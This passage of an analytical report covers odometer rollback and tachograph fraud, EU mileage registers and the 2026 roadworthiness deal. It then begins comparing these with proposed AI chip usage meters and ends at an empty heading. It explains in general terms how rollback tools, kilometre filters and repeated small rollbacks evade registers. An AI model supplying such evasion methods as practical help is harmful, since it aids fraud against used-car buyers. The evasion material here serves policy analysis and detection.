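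The list shows that the flaws are security vulnerabilities and which versions have them, but not whether an attacker could use them to alter records, extract keys or do something else, or whether anyone has. Keeping the details secret makes sense while thousands of trucks are still waiting for the patch, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how urgent the patch is.

The deadline for installing the VDO update is the unit's next periodic inspection, or its first installation if it is not yet in a vehicle. The Institute of Transport Administration's *Commission confirms Smart Tachograph Version 2 mandatory software update* (2026) told British transport managers that the update applied "with immediate effect", but only the obligation is immediate. Inspections take place every two years, so a VDO unit that passed one on 14 July 2026 could run the vulnerable software until July 2028.

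The Joint Research Centre gives no reason for the delay, but an obvious practical reason is that workshops install the software and each truck has to visit one for its inspection anyway. If every truck were recalled at once, hauliers would lose working days and the workshops might be overwhelmed. However, the delay lets a haulier who benefits from a flaw wait until the last permitted day to fix it, while an honest haulier who updates early only fixes a flaw he was not exploiting. A patch for a chip meter would raise the same problem if the chip's holder could choose when to install it.

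Having to pay for an update gives even honest hauliers a reason to delay it. According to Trans.info's *Mandatory tachograph security updates are coming. But who should pay?*, Stoneridge will cover the cost of its updates, while Continental's tachograph business, now called AUMOVIO, requires a paid voucher for the software. IRU, the hauliers' international body, argues that hauliers bought approved devices in good faith and should not pay to fix flaws found afterwards. It also points out that Stoneridge's decision shows manufacturers can comply with EU rules without charging.

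TLP, a Polish hauliers' association, has demanded free updates, refunds and payment for the extra workshop labour. It has given its members a form for recording charges and says it has prepared further legal steps. The 2014 regulation partly supports the hauliers' case because it makes manufacturers responsible for preventing or mitigating the exploitation of vulnerabilities, but it does not settle who pays the workshop. Free updates are better for security because any charge discourages people from installing them before they must.

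### Has fraud fallen?

It is not yet clear whether the smart tachograph has reduced fraud. The regulations and the trade reports on the changeover describe equipment and deadlines but do not compare fraud before and after. In Fleet.ie's *EU road transport ready for smart tacho deadline (G2V2)*, IRU's Raluca Marian called the change "a good step for further digitalisation", including for targeted enforcement, but this is her opinion of the tools, not a measurement of their effect.

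The EU's inspection figures for 2021 and 2022 are too early to cover version 2, and they predate the requirement for countries to equip their officers with radio readers. The roadside cases of 2025 and 2026 show that manipulation continues, but most reports do not identify the generation of tachograph. The patches show that approved units had vulnerabilities, but not that drivers exploited them.

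There are good reasons to expect some reduction in tampering, because a driver who wants to hide two hours at the wheel now has to falsify the motion sensor, deal with the satellite signal and avoid a later position that contradicts the odometer. This probably deters people who would once have used only a magnet. It may do much less against a supplier who can sell a device that handles both the motion and satellite signals.

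The replacement timetable could help test whether the new equipment reduced fraud. Trucks in international transport had to change their tachographs by the end of 2024 or by August 2025, while domestic trucks did not. If random checks covered both groups before and after those dates, a fall in fraud only among the international trucks would be evidence that the equipment worked. The comparison with domestic trucks matters because officers also gained access to older records at the end of 2024, which affected both groups.

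Researchers would need to follow the same firms, in case hauliers moved their most suspect trucks to domestic routes. They would also need a measure of fraud that does not depend on the tachograph, such as camera sightings or toll records. Otherwise fraud would appear to rise when the alarm improved and fall when hauliers found better ways to avoid it.

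## How odometers are rolled back and how common it is

A car's odometer has far less protection than a smart tachograph. No satellite receiver checks the distance it records, and no officer reads it by radio. A seller can lower the reading in a few minutes, long after the car was driven.

### Where a car keeps its total

A sensor on a wheel or in the gearbox sends pulses as the car moves. One of the car's control units, the small computers that manage its parts, converts the pulses into distance and adds it to a total in memory that keeps its contents without power. The dashboard displays this total. Other control units may keep copies, either because they use the distance, for example to schedule a service, or because the manufacturer wants a backup. *Odometer tampering*, a study for the European Parliament (Pastori and Vergnani, 2017), lists such copies among the possible protections. If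 someone changes one copy, the others can still show the true mileage and be used to restore it.

Cars have a diagnostic port so that mechanics can communicate with the control units to find faults. A typical rollback tool is a small box that plugs into this port and overwrites the recorded mileage with a number the user types in. Industry experts told Pastori and Vergnani that cheating seemed to have become easier since odometers went digital. Even a skilled technician struggles to detect or prove a change afterwards. The copies of the mileage help only if the cheat misses one and someone later compares it with the dashboard.

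Changing the odometer reading may be the easiest part of the fraud. *The Incidence Rate of Odometer Fraud* (2002), by the US road safety agency NHTSA, describes a typical American scheme. The cheat buys a two- or three-year-old fleet car with high mileage at an auction, lowers the reading to about the average for its age, cleans the interior, replaces worn pedals and sells the car to an unsuspecting dealer. Some cheats also used stencils, glue or nail polish remover to alter the mileage on the title, the document that proves ownership.

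### Filters that stop the count

Other devices, called "kilometre filters", stop the odometer from counting some of the distance while the car is moving. ADAC, the German motoring club, wrote in 2025 that they had existed for 20 years. Like the interruptor in a tachograph cable, they cause under-recording.

Suppose a car covers 60,000 km in two years and its owner wants it to show 30,000. If he uses a rollback tool, the odometer shows the true distance until he changes it, and a garage may have recorded a high reading before then. With a filter that hides half the distance, the odometer climbs steadily to 30,000, so there is never a higher reading to record. The copies in other control units may also agree, if the filter alters the signal before it reaches any of them. ADAC therefore argues that databases of readings are not enough and that manufacturers must protect the mileage at its source.

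A filter only affects distance driven after it is installed, so it suits drivers who know early that mileage will cost them money, such as those whose leases have a mileage allowance. Holders of AI chips under a usage limit would probably be in a similar position, because they would know about the limit from the start.

### What a seller gains

Rolling back a car's odometer raises its price by €2,000 to €5,000 on average, according to EU Reporter's *Fighting #MileageFraud on used cars*, which covered the European Parliament's debate in 2018. Pastori and Vergnani found rollback tools on sale from about €150. A seller with a €150 tool would earn back at least 13 times its price on the first car, and could then use it on other cars or charge for the service.

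Someone who rolled back an odometer could face up to two years in prison in France but a €226 fine in Slovakia. A Slovak dealer caught for one in ten of the cars they rolled back would have paid an average of about €23 in fines per rolled-back car.

Fraud also lowers the price that honest sellers get. Pastori and Vergnani describe an analysis by the accounting firm PwC in which buyers who suspect cheating deduct a "risk premium" from the asking price of any car. Suppose a car is worth €8,000, a rollback would make it look worth €11,000, and buyers deduct €1,000. An honest seller gets €7,000 and a cheat gets €10,000. The honest seller loses €1,000 because of the deduction, and the cheat still gets €3,000 more than the honest seller.

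### Why the tools are hard to ban

The same tools have legitimate uses. Repairers who fix dashboards with faulty pixels or motors may need to adjust the odometer (ADAC, 2021). A garage that replaces a broken dashboard unit might have to enter the car's true mileage in the new one. But ADAC says such adjustments are rarely necessary, so legitimate repairs are unlikely to explain the size of the market.

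In WRTV's *Odometer fraud up 14% in Indiana, according to Carfax*, an instrument repairer demonstrates on a 2015 Kia what he calls a "mileage correction tool", which anyone can buy online. The European Parliament's *Odometer manipulation in motor vehicles* (2018) includes, among its proposed amendments, a complaint that such hardware and software are freely available in the EU and that this is not a criminal offence. A ban on every device that can write a mileage would also affect legitimate repairers. If a ban covered only devices intended for fraud, prosecutors would have to prove what the seller intended, and sellers choose their words carefully. Licensing the tools to approved garages might be more practical than a ban, but experience with tachograph workshop cards shows that some licensed fitters cheat too.

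### Where the European figures come from

The most widely quoted estimates are that 5 to 12 per cent of used cars sold domestically and 30 to 50 per cent of those sold across borders have false mileages, at a cost of €5.6 to €9.6 billion a year. The final resolution, summarised in the European Parliament's *Odometer manipulation in motor vehicles*, attributes the percentages to "studies". Pastori and Vergnani trace all these figures to a single 2010 study by the firm CRM for Car-Pass, the Belgian mileage registration body.

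CRM used data from Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. The 5 and 12 per cent figures were its "low" and "high" scenarios, and the 30 to 50 per cent figure was an indicative range. The two scenarios are not statistical limits, so the true rate could be lower than 5 per cent or higher than 12, although the Parliament treated them as a minimum and a maximum in 2013.

Later sources state the cross-border figure even more loosely. CITA's *EU Parliament calls on Commission to tackle odometer manipulation*, a joint statement by inspection, police and motoring bodies, says that odometer manipulation affects up to 40 per cent of used cars traded across EU borders. FIA Region I's *The European Parliament sets out to end mileage fraud* (2018) gives the same percentage for used cars in Europe generally, which would include the much larger number sold domestically. EU Reporter says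 that the likelihood of manipulation reaches 80 per cent for imported cars in countries such as Bulgaria, Slovakia and Poland, but does not explain how that figure was obtained.

National estimates, most of them collected by Pastori and Vergnani, vary even more.

| Estimate | Cars covered | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 5–12% | Domestic sales | CRM's two scenarios |
| About 33% | German used cars, 2011 | Munich police and the inspection company TÜV Süd |
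| 11.3% | French sales, 2013 | A motorists' association |
| 11% | Cars for sale in Ireland, 2017 | Cartell.ie, which sells vehicle histories |
| 37% | Czech sales, 2014 | A member of the European Parliament |
| 50% | Italian sales | An investigative book |
| 2.2% | German cars diagnosed, 2025–26 | TÜV NORD's diagnostic checks |

The estimate in the last row has the clearest method. TÜV NORD, another German inspection company, analysed 23,763 vehicle diagnoses from January 2025 to September 2026 and found tampering in 2.2 per cent of the vehicles, or about 520. The tampered odometers understated the distance driven by 32,000 km on average. Diesel cars had the highest rate of tampering, at 2.9 per cent, and the average understatement among those tampered with was 44,500 km.

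If a third of those vehicles had false readings, TÜV NORD should have found nearly 8,000. Fraud may have fallen since 2011, and people who pay for a diagnosis may own better cars than average. A diagnosis could also miss tampering if the cheat changed every copy of the reading or used a filter. But for missed tampering alone to explain the gap, TÜV NORD would have to have missed about 14 tampered cars for each one it found. The police estimate was probably much too high, at least for German cars today.

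Belgian inspections also provide a direct check on the cross-border range. From November 2016 to July 2017, inspectors compared the odometers of 6,248 cars and vans imported from the Netherlands with their latest Dutch readings. In 596 cases, or 9.5 per cent, the odometer showed at least 5,000 km less. The rate for 2015, before the comparison began, was an estimated 20 per cent. Both rates are below CRM's 30 per cent, although one pair of countries cannot represent the whole trade.

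### Why the cost estimates differ

CRM put the annual loss in its five countries at €1.4 to €2.8 billion, counting inflated prices and extra repairs. Its estimate for the whole EU is three to four times larger, so roughly three-quarters of the total comes from countries it didn't study. Munich police and TÜV Süd estimated a loss of about €6 billion in Germany alone, more than twice CRM's highest figure for Germany and four other countries combined. Most of that gap probably comes from their assumption that a third of cars were affected.

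The CITA statement gives a different EU total of €8.9 billion a year, which it says excludes fraud in domestic sales. That total is hard to reconcile with import data. At a loss of €5,000 per car, it would mean about 1.8 million tampered imports a year. If 40 per cent of imports had false readings, there would be about 4.5 million imports a year. In a 2014 European Commission survey, only 3.6 per cent of used-car buyers had bought their car abroad. If those purchases were the whole cross-border trade, Europeans would have to buy more than 120 million used cars a year to reach 4.5 million imports. The five largest national markets together sold about 24 million in 2012.

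Dealers also import cars and resell them at home, and the survey would not count those as purchases from abroad. Repairs might also raise the loss above €5,000. But the €8.9 billion depends heavily on how many cars dealers import, and the statement does not give that number.

### The American count

NHTSA's estimate is older but better supported. The agency took a nationally representative sample of 10,000 vehicles and searched their records at Carfax, a company that sells vehicle histories, for odometer readings lower than an earlier one. It then added an estimate, based on a large file of known frauds, for "hidden" rollbacks, in which the false reading was still higher than any mileage on an earlier title.

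NHTSA estimated a 3.47 per cent chance that someone would roll back a vehicle's odometer during its first 11 years (confidence bounds of 2.68 and 4.26 per cent). It calculated that this meant 452,000 cases a year. Buyers overpaid by an average of $2,336, or $1,056 million a year in total, not counting any extra costs for repairs, finance, insurance and tax.

The 3.47 per cent covers 11 years of a vehicle's life, whereas CRM's 5 per cent is a share of sales, so the two are not directly comparable. Pastori and Vergnani cite sales of 40 million used cars a year in the US. At that volume, 452,000 cases would be 1.1 per cent of sales, and CRM's domestic estimates would be roughly four to eleven times the American rate. Some of the difference may be real, because US law has long required sellers to state the mileage on the title. Some probably arises because the American figure comes from a sample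 and CRM's come from a set of scenarios.

NHTSA later repeated the figure of more than 450,000 vehicles a year in a consumer warning. The warning's definition of odometer fraud includes disconnecting the odometer, but the 2002 method would miss most such cases because a disconnected odometer does not produce a lower reading later.

Newer American figures come mainly from Carfax, which has a commercial interest in buyers' fear of fraud. Carfax's *Odometer Rollbacks See Dramatic Jump of 14% to 2.45 Million Vehicles* (2025) counts suspected cases among all cars on the road. If each car stays in use for eight years after the fraud, that total implies about 300,000 new cases a year, fewer than NHTSA estimated in 2002. Carfax attributes the spread of tampering to cheap tools, but adds that more frequent mileage records help it find discrepancies. The 14 per cent rise could therefore reflect more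 fraud, better detection or both. Claims Journal (2025), using the same data, reports an average loss of about $3,300 per car.

Official counts also depend on how well agencies detect rollbacks. Investigators at the Wisconsin DMV, the state's vehicle registration agency, identified nearly 6,000 rolled-back vehicles in 2024, up from 1,736 in 2023. Carfax's national count rose by only 4 per cent over the same period, so much of Wisconsin's increase probably came from better detection. The Wisconsin odometers had been rolled back by more than 100,000 miles on average, which suggests that investigators mostly found the most blatant cases.

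European companies that sell vehicle histories also publish estimates of odometer fraud. carVertical bases its figures for 17 countries on reports its customers bought. People are more likely to buy a report on a car they distrust, which would make fraud look more common than it is.

### What the EU demands of manufacturers

The EU has required odometer protection in new car models since September 2017 and in all new cars since September 2018. Regulation 2017/1151 requires manufacturers to "effectively deter reprogramming of the odometer readings" in the car's wiring network, its powertrain controllers and any unit that sends data remotely. Manufacturers must also include "write-protect features", and the type-approval authority must approve their methods.

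The regulation did not require anyone to test those methods. Ismail Ertug, the member of the European Parliament who led its work on the subject, noted in one of the 2018 amendments that manufacturers only had to supply information and explanations. In *Schutz der Wegstreckenablage*, the German carmakers' association VDA likewise describes a duty to document how the stored distance is protected. ADAC complains in *Manipulationsschutz für Tacho und Keyless* that the law does not specify what the protection must look like.

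ADAC tested three cars built after the rule took effect: a 2019 Ford Kuga, a 2019 Peugeot 208 and a 2020 Opel Grandland X. Autohub reports that the club altered the mileage of all three with a freely available device. According to tuningblog, ADAC's research indicated that about 170 other models launched since 2019 were equally vulnerable.

Three cars are enough to show that type approval did not guarantee working protection, but too few to show how many models have it. Periskopi reports that ADAC searched relevant websites and found signs that the Volkswagen Golf 8 and the new Audi A3 were better protected. This is weaker evidence than a test, because a rollback tool might exist without being advertised.

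In May 2018 the Parliament asked for a test method or for evaluation under Common Criteria, the scheme already used for tachographs. The carmakers' international association had resisted this idea because it considered Common Criteria poor value, and preferred that mileages be recorded more often. The European carmakers' association and the supplier Continental had also warned that if every car had the same protection, one successful attack would work on all of them.

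The proposal, as Pastori and Vergnani describe it, set common requirements and let each manufacturer choose how to meet them. The objection would be serious against a single compulsory design, but an evaluator could test two quite different designs against the same requirements. As of June 2026, ADAC's entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Einführung neuer Regelungen in der WLTP-Verordnung (EU) 2017/1151 zur Verhinderung von Manipulation* (2024), still called for the law to specify technical protection.

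The rules are becoming stricter. GlobalAutoRegs records an amendment to the UN's odometer requirements, in force since 26 September 2025, that covers tampering with both stored and displayed mileage. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024), known as Euro 7, has applied to new car models since 29 November 2026 and will apply to all new cars a year later. Manufacturers must minimise weaknesses that could allow odometer tampering throughout the car's life. They must also take all possible measures to remove any weakness that is found, for example with a software update.

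Manufacturers will still sign a declaration that they comply with the anti-tampering rules. But national authorities must also verify "whether vehicles can be tampered with" when they check cars in use or on the market, and the regulation's definition of tampering includes the odometer. This could finally lead to official tests like ADAC's. However, the duty appears in an article about pollution controls, so authorities may give the odometer little attention.

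Euro 7 also bars manufacturers from citing tampering as a reason to deny independent firms the tools needed to install compatible parts, unless they can show that the refusal is proportionate. Without this rule, a manufacturer could cite odometer fraud to keep repair work for its own garages.

### Why manufacturers had little to lose

Odometer rollback mainly harms used-car buyers, who pay the previous owner rather than the manufacturer. The first owner, who is the manufacturer's customer, might even profit from an odometer that is easy to alter. A carmaker could therefore expect to lose few sales because of weak protection, and without a test it ran little risk of losing type approval.

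Protecting odometers might have cost little. The international motoring federation FIA estimated in 2014 that secure chips would add about €1 per car. According to Auto-Medienportal, ADAC calculated that this would come to €3 million a year for Germany's three million new cars, compared with the police estimate of €6 billion in damage. Even if the true damage was a tenth of that, preventing 1 per cent of it would have covered the cost of the chips. But the €1 may not include design and testing, and a secure chip would still store a false total if a filter had altered the signal.

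Manufacturers already used secure hardware in immobilisers, which prevent a thief from starting the engine without the right key. They may have secured odometers later because a car's first owner notices a theft but does not suffer from a rollback after he sells the car.

EU Reporter lists manufacturers among those who lose money to odometer fraud. One likely reason is that a rolled-back car can appear to be within its warranty's mileage limit, so the manufacturer may pay for repairs it does not owe. Auto-Medienportal reports that ADAC suspected the industry also found weak protection useful, because it let someone erase the kilometres a new car had covered before delivery and hand it over as "undriven". This suspicion does not prove that any manufacturer kept odometers weak on purpose.

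## Mileage registers and what they can and cannot detect

A mileage register keeps dated copies of a car's odometer readings in a central database, where a seller cannot change them. It does not protect the odometer itself, so a seller can still lower the figure on the dashboard, but a buyer who checks the register will see if an earlier reading was higher. Campaigners most often urge other European countries to copy the registers in Belgium and the Netherlands.

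### Belgium's Car-Pass

The Belgian Chamber of Representatives passed a law against odometer fraud on 11 June 2004. Belgium's mileage register is named after Car-Pass, the non-profit association that runs it. Garages, tyre fitters, body shops and inspection centres must report the odometer reading and the date whenever they work on a car. Anyone who sells a used car must give the buyer a certificate listing these readings, which protects buyers who would not have thought to ask for one.

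Car-Pass processed 19.38 million readings in 2023. It attributes this record number partly to connected cars, which send data to their manufacturer over a mobile link. Belgium has about six million cars, so the total averages roughly three readings per car a year, or somewhat fewer if vans are included. The number varies widely between cars, and an old car that rarely visits a garage may have one reading a year or none. Importers must pass on the readings from connected cars, but Car-Pass complained in its report on 2022 that some were not doing so.

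Car-Pass' *A study for the European Parliament calls for concerted action* describes odometer readings at every service as the key to the system's success. Roadworthiness inspections alone produce too few readings, because EU law lets a country wait until a car is four years old before its first inspection. By then, a company car may have covered well over 100,000 km and changed hands.

### The Dutch register

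The Dutch register began as a voluntary scheme in the 1990s. The national vehicle authority, RDW, took it over in 2014, when reporting became compulsory for garages. As in Belgium, the readings come from repairs as well as inspections.

The Dutch and Belgian systems differ mainly in what they show a buyer. RDW's free online check gives a verdict on whether the car's readings form a logical series, while the Belgian certificate lists the readings. A verdict is easier to understand, but a list can reveal more. If a car gained 25,000 km a year for five years and then only 10,000 km in total over the next three, the series would be logical because the total never falls, but a buyer with the list might ask why the car was suddenly driven so much less.

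### How much a seller can still hide

Suppose a garage last recorded a car at 120,000 km and the car has now covered 190,000 km. If the seller rolls the odometer back to 90,000 km, the register exposes the rollback, because the reading is lower than the one on record. If he rolls it back to 130,000 km, he hides 60,000 km undetected. The most he can hide this way is the 70,000 km driven since the last reading, by rolling it back to 120,000 km.

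More frequent readings reduce this margin. The table shows the most mileage a seller could hide just before the next reading is due, for a car driven 20,000 km a year.

| Readings | Most the seller can hide |
|---|---|
| None until a first inspection at four years | 80,000 km |
| Every two years | 40,000 km |
| Every year | 20,000 km |
| Every three months | 5,000 km |

The tampered cars that TÜV NORD found in Germany had been rolled back by 32,000 km on average. A rollback that large would be possible on this car with readings every two years, but not with yearly readings. If an average rollback of 32,000 km adds €2,000 to €5,000 to the price, and the gain is proportional to the distance, hiding 5,000 km would earn only about €300 to €800. This estimate is rough because it combines a European price estimate with a German distance, but it is still more than the €150 that a cheap rollback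 tool costs. Quarterly readings would therefore make the fraud much less profitable, but it could still make money.

The limit of 70,000 km also holds only if the 120,000 km reading was true. An owner could lower the odometer before every visit to the garage, so that each false reading becomes the baseline for the next. If he drives 20,000 km a year and removes 10,000 before each annual service, the register will show 50,000 km after five years, when the car has covered 100,000. Each rollback is within the margin for yearly readings, but together they hide 50,000 km, two and a half times that margin.

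### An odometer that was never right

A kilometre filter that hides half the distance would also leave the register showing 50,000 km after five years. More frequent readings expose the repeated rollbacks but not the filter. The table shows the first year for two owners who each drive 20,000 km, one with a filter and one who rolls his odometer back just before a service in December.

| End of | True distance | Odometer with a filter | Odometer rolled back in December |
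|---|---|---|---|
| March | 5,000 km | 2,500 km | 5,000 km |
| June | 10,000 km | 5,000 km | 10,000 km |
| September | 15,000 km | 7,500 km | 15,000 km |
| December | 20,000 km | 10,000 km | 10,000 km |

With yearly readings, the two cars have identical records. If each car also sends a reading every three months, the second car's recorded mileage drops from 15,000 km to 10,000 km, which reveals the rollback. The recorded mileage of the car with the filter would still rise steadily, even with hourly readings.

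A connected car may send its manufacturer the same false total. Detecting the mileage filter would require an independent source, such as distance calculated from satellite positions, or fuel purchases that are too high for the recorded mileage. Similarly, a chip meter that missed half the computation from its first day would produce an equally consistent history, no matter how many inspectors recorded its readings.

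Registers also contain honest mistakes. If garages mistyped one reading in 10,000, Belgium's register would have gained about 1,900 false entries in 2023. If a mechanic types 210,000 instead of 120,000, an honest owner will seem to have rolled back the odometer at the next service, so the register needs a way to correct entries. But anyone who can correct a mistake can also remove a true reading that a seller wants to hide, so someone has to supervise the corrections.

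### What the fraud counts leave out

The effect of either register on fraud is hard to measure. Belgium has no reliable fraud rate from before its register, because detecting a rollback requires dated odometer readings, which the register was created to collect. The Netherlands had readings before 2014, but only from firms that chose to take part. Comparing fraud rates before and after that year would therefore mix any change in fraud with a change in coverage.

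Car-Pass reported fewer cases of odometer fraud in 2022, especially among imported cars. However, sellers also requested fewer certificates that year, so there were fewer chances to find a rollback. In 2023 requests rose by 7 per cent, and Car-Pass mentioned some blatant cases. Without the number of cases and the number of cars checked each year, we cannot tell from these reports whether the rate of fraud changed.

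Detected cases should also fall faster than fraud itself, because sellers who know what reading the register holds will tend not to roll back below it. If the register holds a reading of 120,000 km, a seller who rolls the odometer back from 190,000 to 130,000 km goes undetected. The count then includes only sellers who are careless or do not know about the register. Even a count of zero would be compatible with a good deal of fraud between the registered reading and the true mileage, although each buyer would lose less.

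Car-Pass is not a neutral judge of the Belgian system, which it runs. It also commissioned the study behind Europe's most quoted fraud figures and wants other countries to adopt its approach. It lists its own ten-year review under a title that ends "goal achieved!". Pastori and Vergnani had less at stake when they recommended the Belgian and Dutch systems as best practice, but their recommendation is not a measurement of how well those systems work.

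The case for registers still seems strong, mainly because a seller cannot hide 100,000 km when the register holds a true reading from last year, whatever the fraud rate was before. Researchers could find out how much fraud remains within the margin by running the same electronic diagnosis on used cars in Belgium and in a country without a register, although this would still miss filters.

### Why the fraud moves across borders

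Suppose the car with 190,000 km was last recorded in the Dutch register at 120,000 km, and a dealer exports it to a country whose inspectors cannot see Dutch readings. He no longer has to keep the odometer above 120,000 km, so he can set it to 60,000 km and hide 130,000 km, almost twice the 70,000 km he could have hidden in the Netherlands. If the new country has a register, its first inspector will enter 60,000 km in good faith, and later readings will be consistent with that entry, making the false mileage look genuine.

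A good national register may therefore push fraud abroad as well as reduce it. According to Car-Pass, the Commission's consumer study of the used-car market found that 14 per cent of respondents in the thirteen countries that joined the EU from 2004 onwards reported mileage fraud, compared with 4 per cent in the fifteen older members. This is consistent with fraud moving abroad, since many used cars are sold from west to east, but the newer members may also have had more domestic fraud. The survey also could not count buyers who never discovered the fraud.

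When the European Parliament took up odometer tampering in 2018, 26 member states prohibited it, but only ten had additional measures for verifying a car's mileage and only six treated tampering as a crime.

EUCARIS, a network that connects national vehicle registers without a central database, could close the gap. An office about to register an imported car can send the car's identification number to the country it came from and receive the data held there, much as card offices use TACHOnet to ask about drivers. If the reply includes the reading of 120,000 km, the dealer can again hide at most 70,000 km.

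After Belgium began making such comparisons for Dutch imports in 2016, the share of vehicles with lowered odometers fell within two years from an estimated 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent. Part of the fall may be due to the later figure leaving out rollbacks of less than 5,000 km. If the fall is mostly real, the prospect of a check roughly halved fraud on this route, though some dealers may have started buying their cars elsewhere.

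Countries that exchange mileage data can share only the readings they have collected. If a country records mileage only at inspections, a three-year-old company car may be exported with no mileage history. High-mileage cars of that age are among the most profitable to roll back.

### Eight and a half years from request to deal

In May 2018 the European Parliament voted by 577 to 32, with 19 abstentions, to ask the Commission for a law on odometer fraud within twelve months. It wanted comparable registers in every country, connected through existing systems such as EUCARIS, and a way for buyers to check a car's mileage no matter where it had been registered. It also wanted countries to punish both the owner who orders a rollback and the person who carries it out.

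The Parliament also suggested studying a blockchain for the readings. A blockchain is a shared record that makes later changes to old entries easy to detect. It would help against a corrupt official who deletes a true reading, but not against an owner who lowers the odometer before the garage reads it. Existing registers are much more vulnerable to fraud by owners than by officials.

Georges Bach, a member of the Parliament, wanted the law in place before the Parliament's term ended in 2019. He argued that the national systems had proved themselves and cost a fraction of the damage caused by mileage fraud, according to ETSC's *EU should act against mileage tampering on second-hand cars* (2018). But the Parliament cannot propose EU laws, and its request did not bind the Commission to a date. The Commission presented its proposals on 24 April 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Preparation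 of the Council meeting (Transport, Telecommunications and Energy)* (2025). The wait for those proposals took up about four-fifths of the time between the Parliament's request and the eventual deal.

The Commission had put the odometer measures into a general revision of the EU's 2014 roadworthiness rules, which also covered emissions tests, electric cars and roadside inspections. This probably added to the delay, because the measures had to wait for the whole revision. Governments agreed their position on 4 December 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

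The next day, newmobility.news' *Europe agrees to adopt Belgian Car-Pass system to combat odometer fraud* (2025) described a system with compulsory readings at inspections and repairs, quarterly reports from connected cars and criminal penalties for tampering. The headline was premature, because the Parliament did not settle its own position until 21 May 2026, when it voted 369 to 126 with 84 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Periodic vehicle checks*.

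The Parliament also wanted garages to record readings and manufacturers to report every three months from a car's first registration. To limit paperwork, its transport committee had restricted the garages' duty to repairs lasting more than an hour, according to the European Parliament's *Periodic roadworthiness tests and technical roadside inspection (Roadworthiness package)*. Garages might then record no reading at an oil change, which is the only work done on many cars in a year.

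### What the 2026 deal requires

Negotiators for the Parliament and the governments reached a provisional deal on 2 December 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Roadworthiness package* (2026). Under the deal, every country will have to enter the odometer readings of cars and vans in a national database after each periodic inspection.

The duty on garages looks weaker than the Belgian one. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter controls on odometer fraud and modern car systems inspections* (2026) reports that countries must find further opportunities to record mileage, including allowing repairers to contribute readings. Europa Press' *La UE acuerda adaptar revisiones técnicas al coche eléctrico* (2026) likewise describes a duty on governments to increase the number of readings between inspections. A voluntary scheme could apparently satisfy this duty, but it would lack the compulsory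 service readings that Car-Pass considers essential.

Manufacturers will have to submit mileage readings from connected cars regularly. It is unclear whether the three-month interval and the criminal penalties in earlier drafts were kept. Europa Press does not give an interval, and neither it nor The Brussels Times mentions criminal penalties.

Authorities, inspectors and the holders of registration certificates will have access to a car's odometer history. Buyers will be able to request it through a central website, and should be reminded before they buy that they can do so. In Belgium the seller has to produce the history without being asked, so a trusting buyer is probably better protected there than he would be elsewhere under the new rules.

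The deal also leaves out yearly inspections for cars and vans more than ten years old, which would have produced more readings. WinFuture's *Mit dem Auto ins Ausland* (2026) reports that the Commission wanted them but both the Parliament and the governments rejected them. In *EU drops annual checks for older cars in vehicle inspection deal* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, called the result the bare minimum for road safety. An old car that covers 10,000 km a year can have up to 20,000 km wound back on its odometer between two-yearly inspections, and yearly ones would have halved that. Few cars of that age send readings to their manufacturer, so any extra readings will have to come from garages.

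The Parliament and the governments still have to formally adopt the deal. Countries will then have three years to write it into national law, so even if adoption comes early in 2027, some may not have a working register until 2030.

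## Where the same weaknesses would appear in an AI chip usage meter

Nobody has yet built a usage meter for AI chips that rival governments could all trust. Researchers have proposed logs kept by the chip, a sealed processor beside it, and outside instruments that measure its power supply or network traffic. All of these have parts much like those people tampered with in trucks and cars, although a chip's surroundings change how much each weakness matters.

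### Logs kept by the chip

AI chips already count much of their own activity. The H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, memory access, network traffic and power, according to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. But engineers designed these counters for finding bugs. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, warn that anyone with full control of the host, the computer the chip is plugged into, can reset, forge or suppress them, much as a vehicle's owner can set an odometer to a false figure.

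NVIDIA's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, collects usage data through a program on the customer's own host. Customers choose whether to install the program, and NVIDIA says that its chips contain no hardware tracking. The service may help an owner who wants to know how busy the chips are, but its data can't serve as proof to someone who distrusts the owner. The service also checks daily that a chip's firmware is genuine, a process called attestation, but only on the recent Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

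*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes logs that the holder could not alter. They would rely on secure boot, a feature that lets a chip run only approved system software, and on a private key inside the chip. The approved software would sign a certificate for each job, recording which code and data produced which result. The difficult part is ensuring that every job gets a certificate. A holder who temporarily switched off secure boot could run jobs without certificates, leaving a genuine but incomplete log, so the proposal counts switching it off as tampering.

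Another design would count operations without describing the jobs. Ansari describes a version with 10,000 small security blocks spread across the chip, each with a usage allowance that falls as the chip works. The blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. No working prototype of such a meter exists, and Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and wide deployment another four years.

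Confidential Computing, which keeps a job's data encrypted while the chip works on it, is further along. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that it did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that covers them by also encrypting the links between chips, so an outsider can now check the set-up of a larger machine. However, attestation shows which software a chip started with, not how many hours it ran. Monfared and colleagues add that other researchers have broken NVIDIA's version at low cost, and that NVIDIA does not claim that it resists advanced physical attacks.

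### A sealed processor beside the chip

FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) separates the meter from the chip. *Part II* of a three-part report on FlexHEG (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a guarantee processor that monitors the chip and a secure enclosure that protects both from tampering. The guarantee processor could count operations across many chips and sign a statement that the total was under an agreed limit, without revealing what the chips were used for.

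In the strongest version, all data and instructions reach the chip through a component that the guarantee processor can read. Petrie and Aarne call this component an interlock. A weaker version could be added to existing chips, for example as a plug-in device that takes measurements from outside, and one such prototype measures power. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) also suggests research into seals and cameras that would reveal tampering with chips already in use.

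Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, but that looks realistic only for retrofits, if at all. They estimate that chips with a built-in version would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace chips without one, counting from when the chip maker starts work. One retrofitted design could probably be ready and tested in under two years, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

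### Instruments outside the chip

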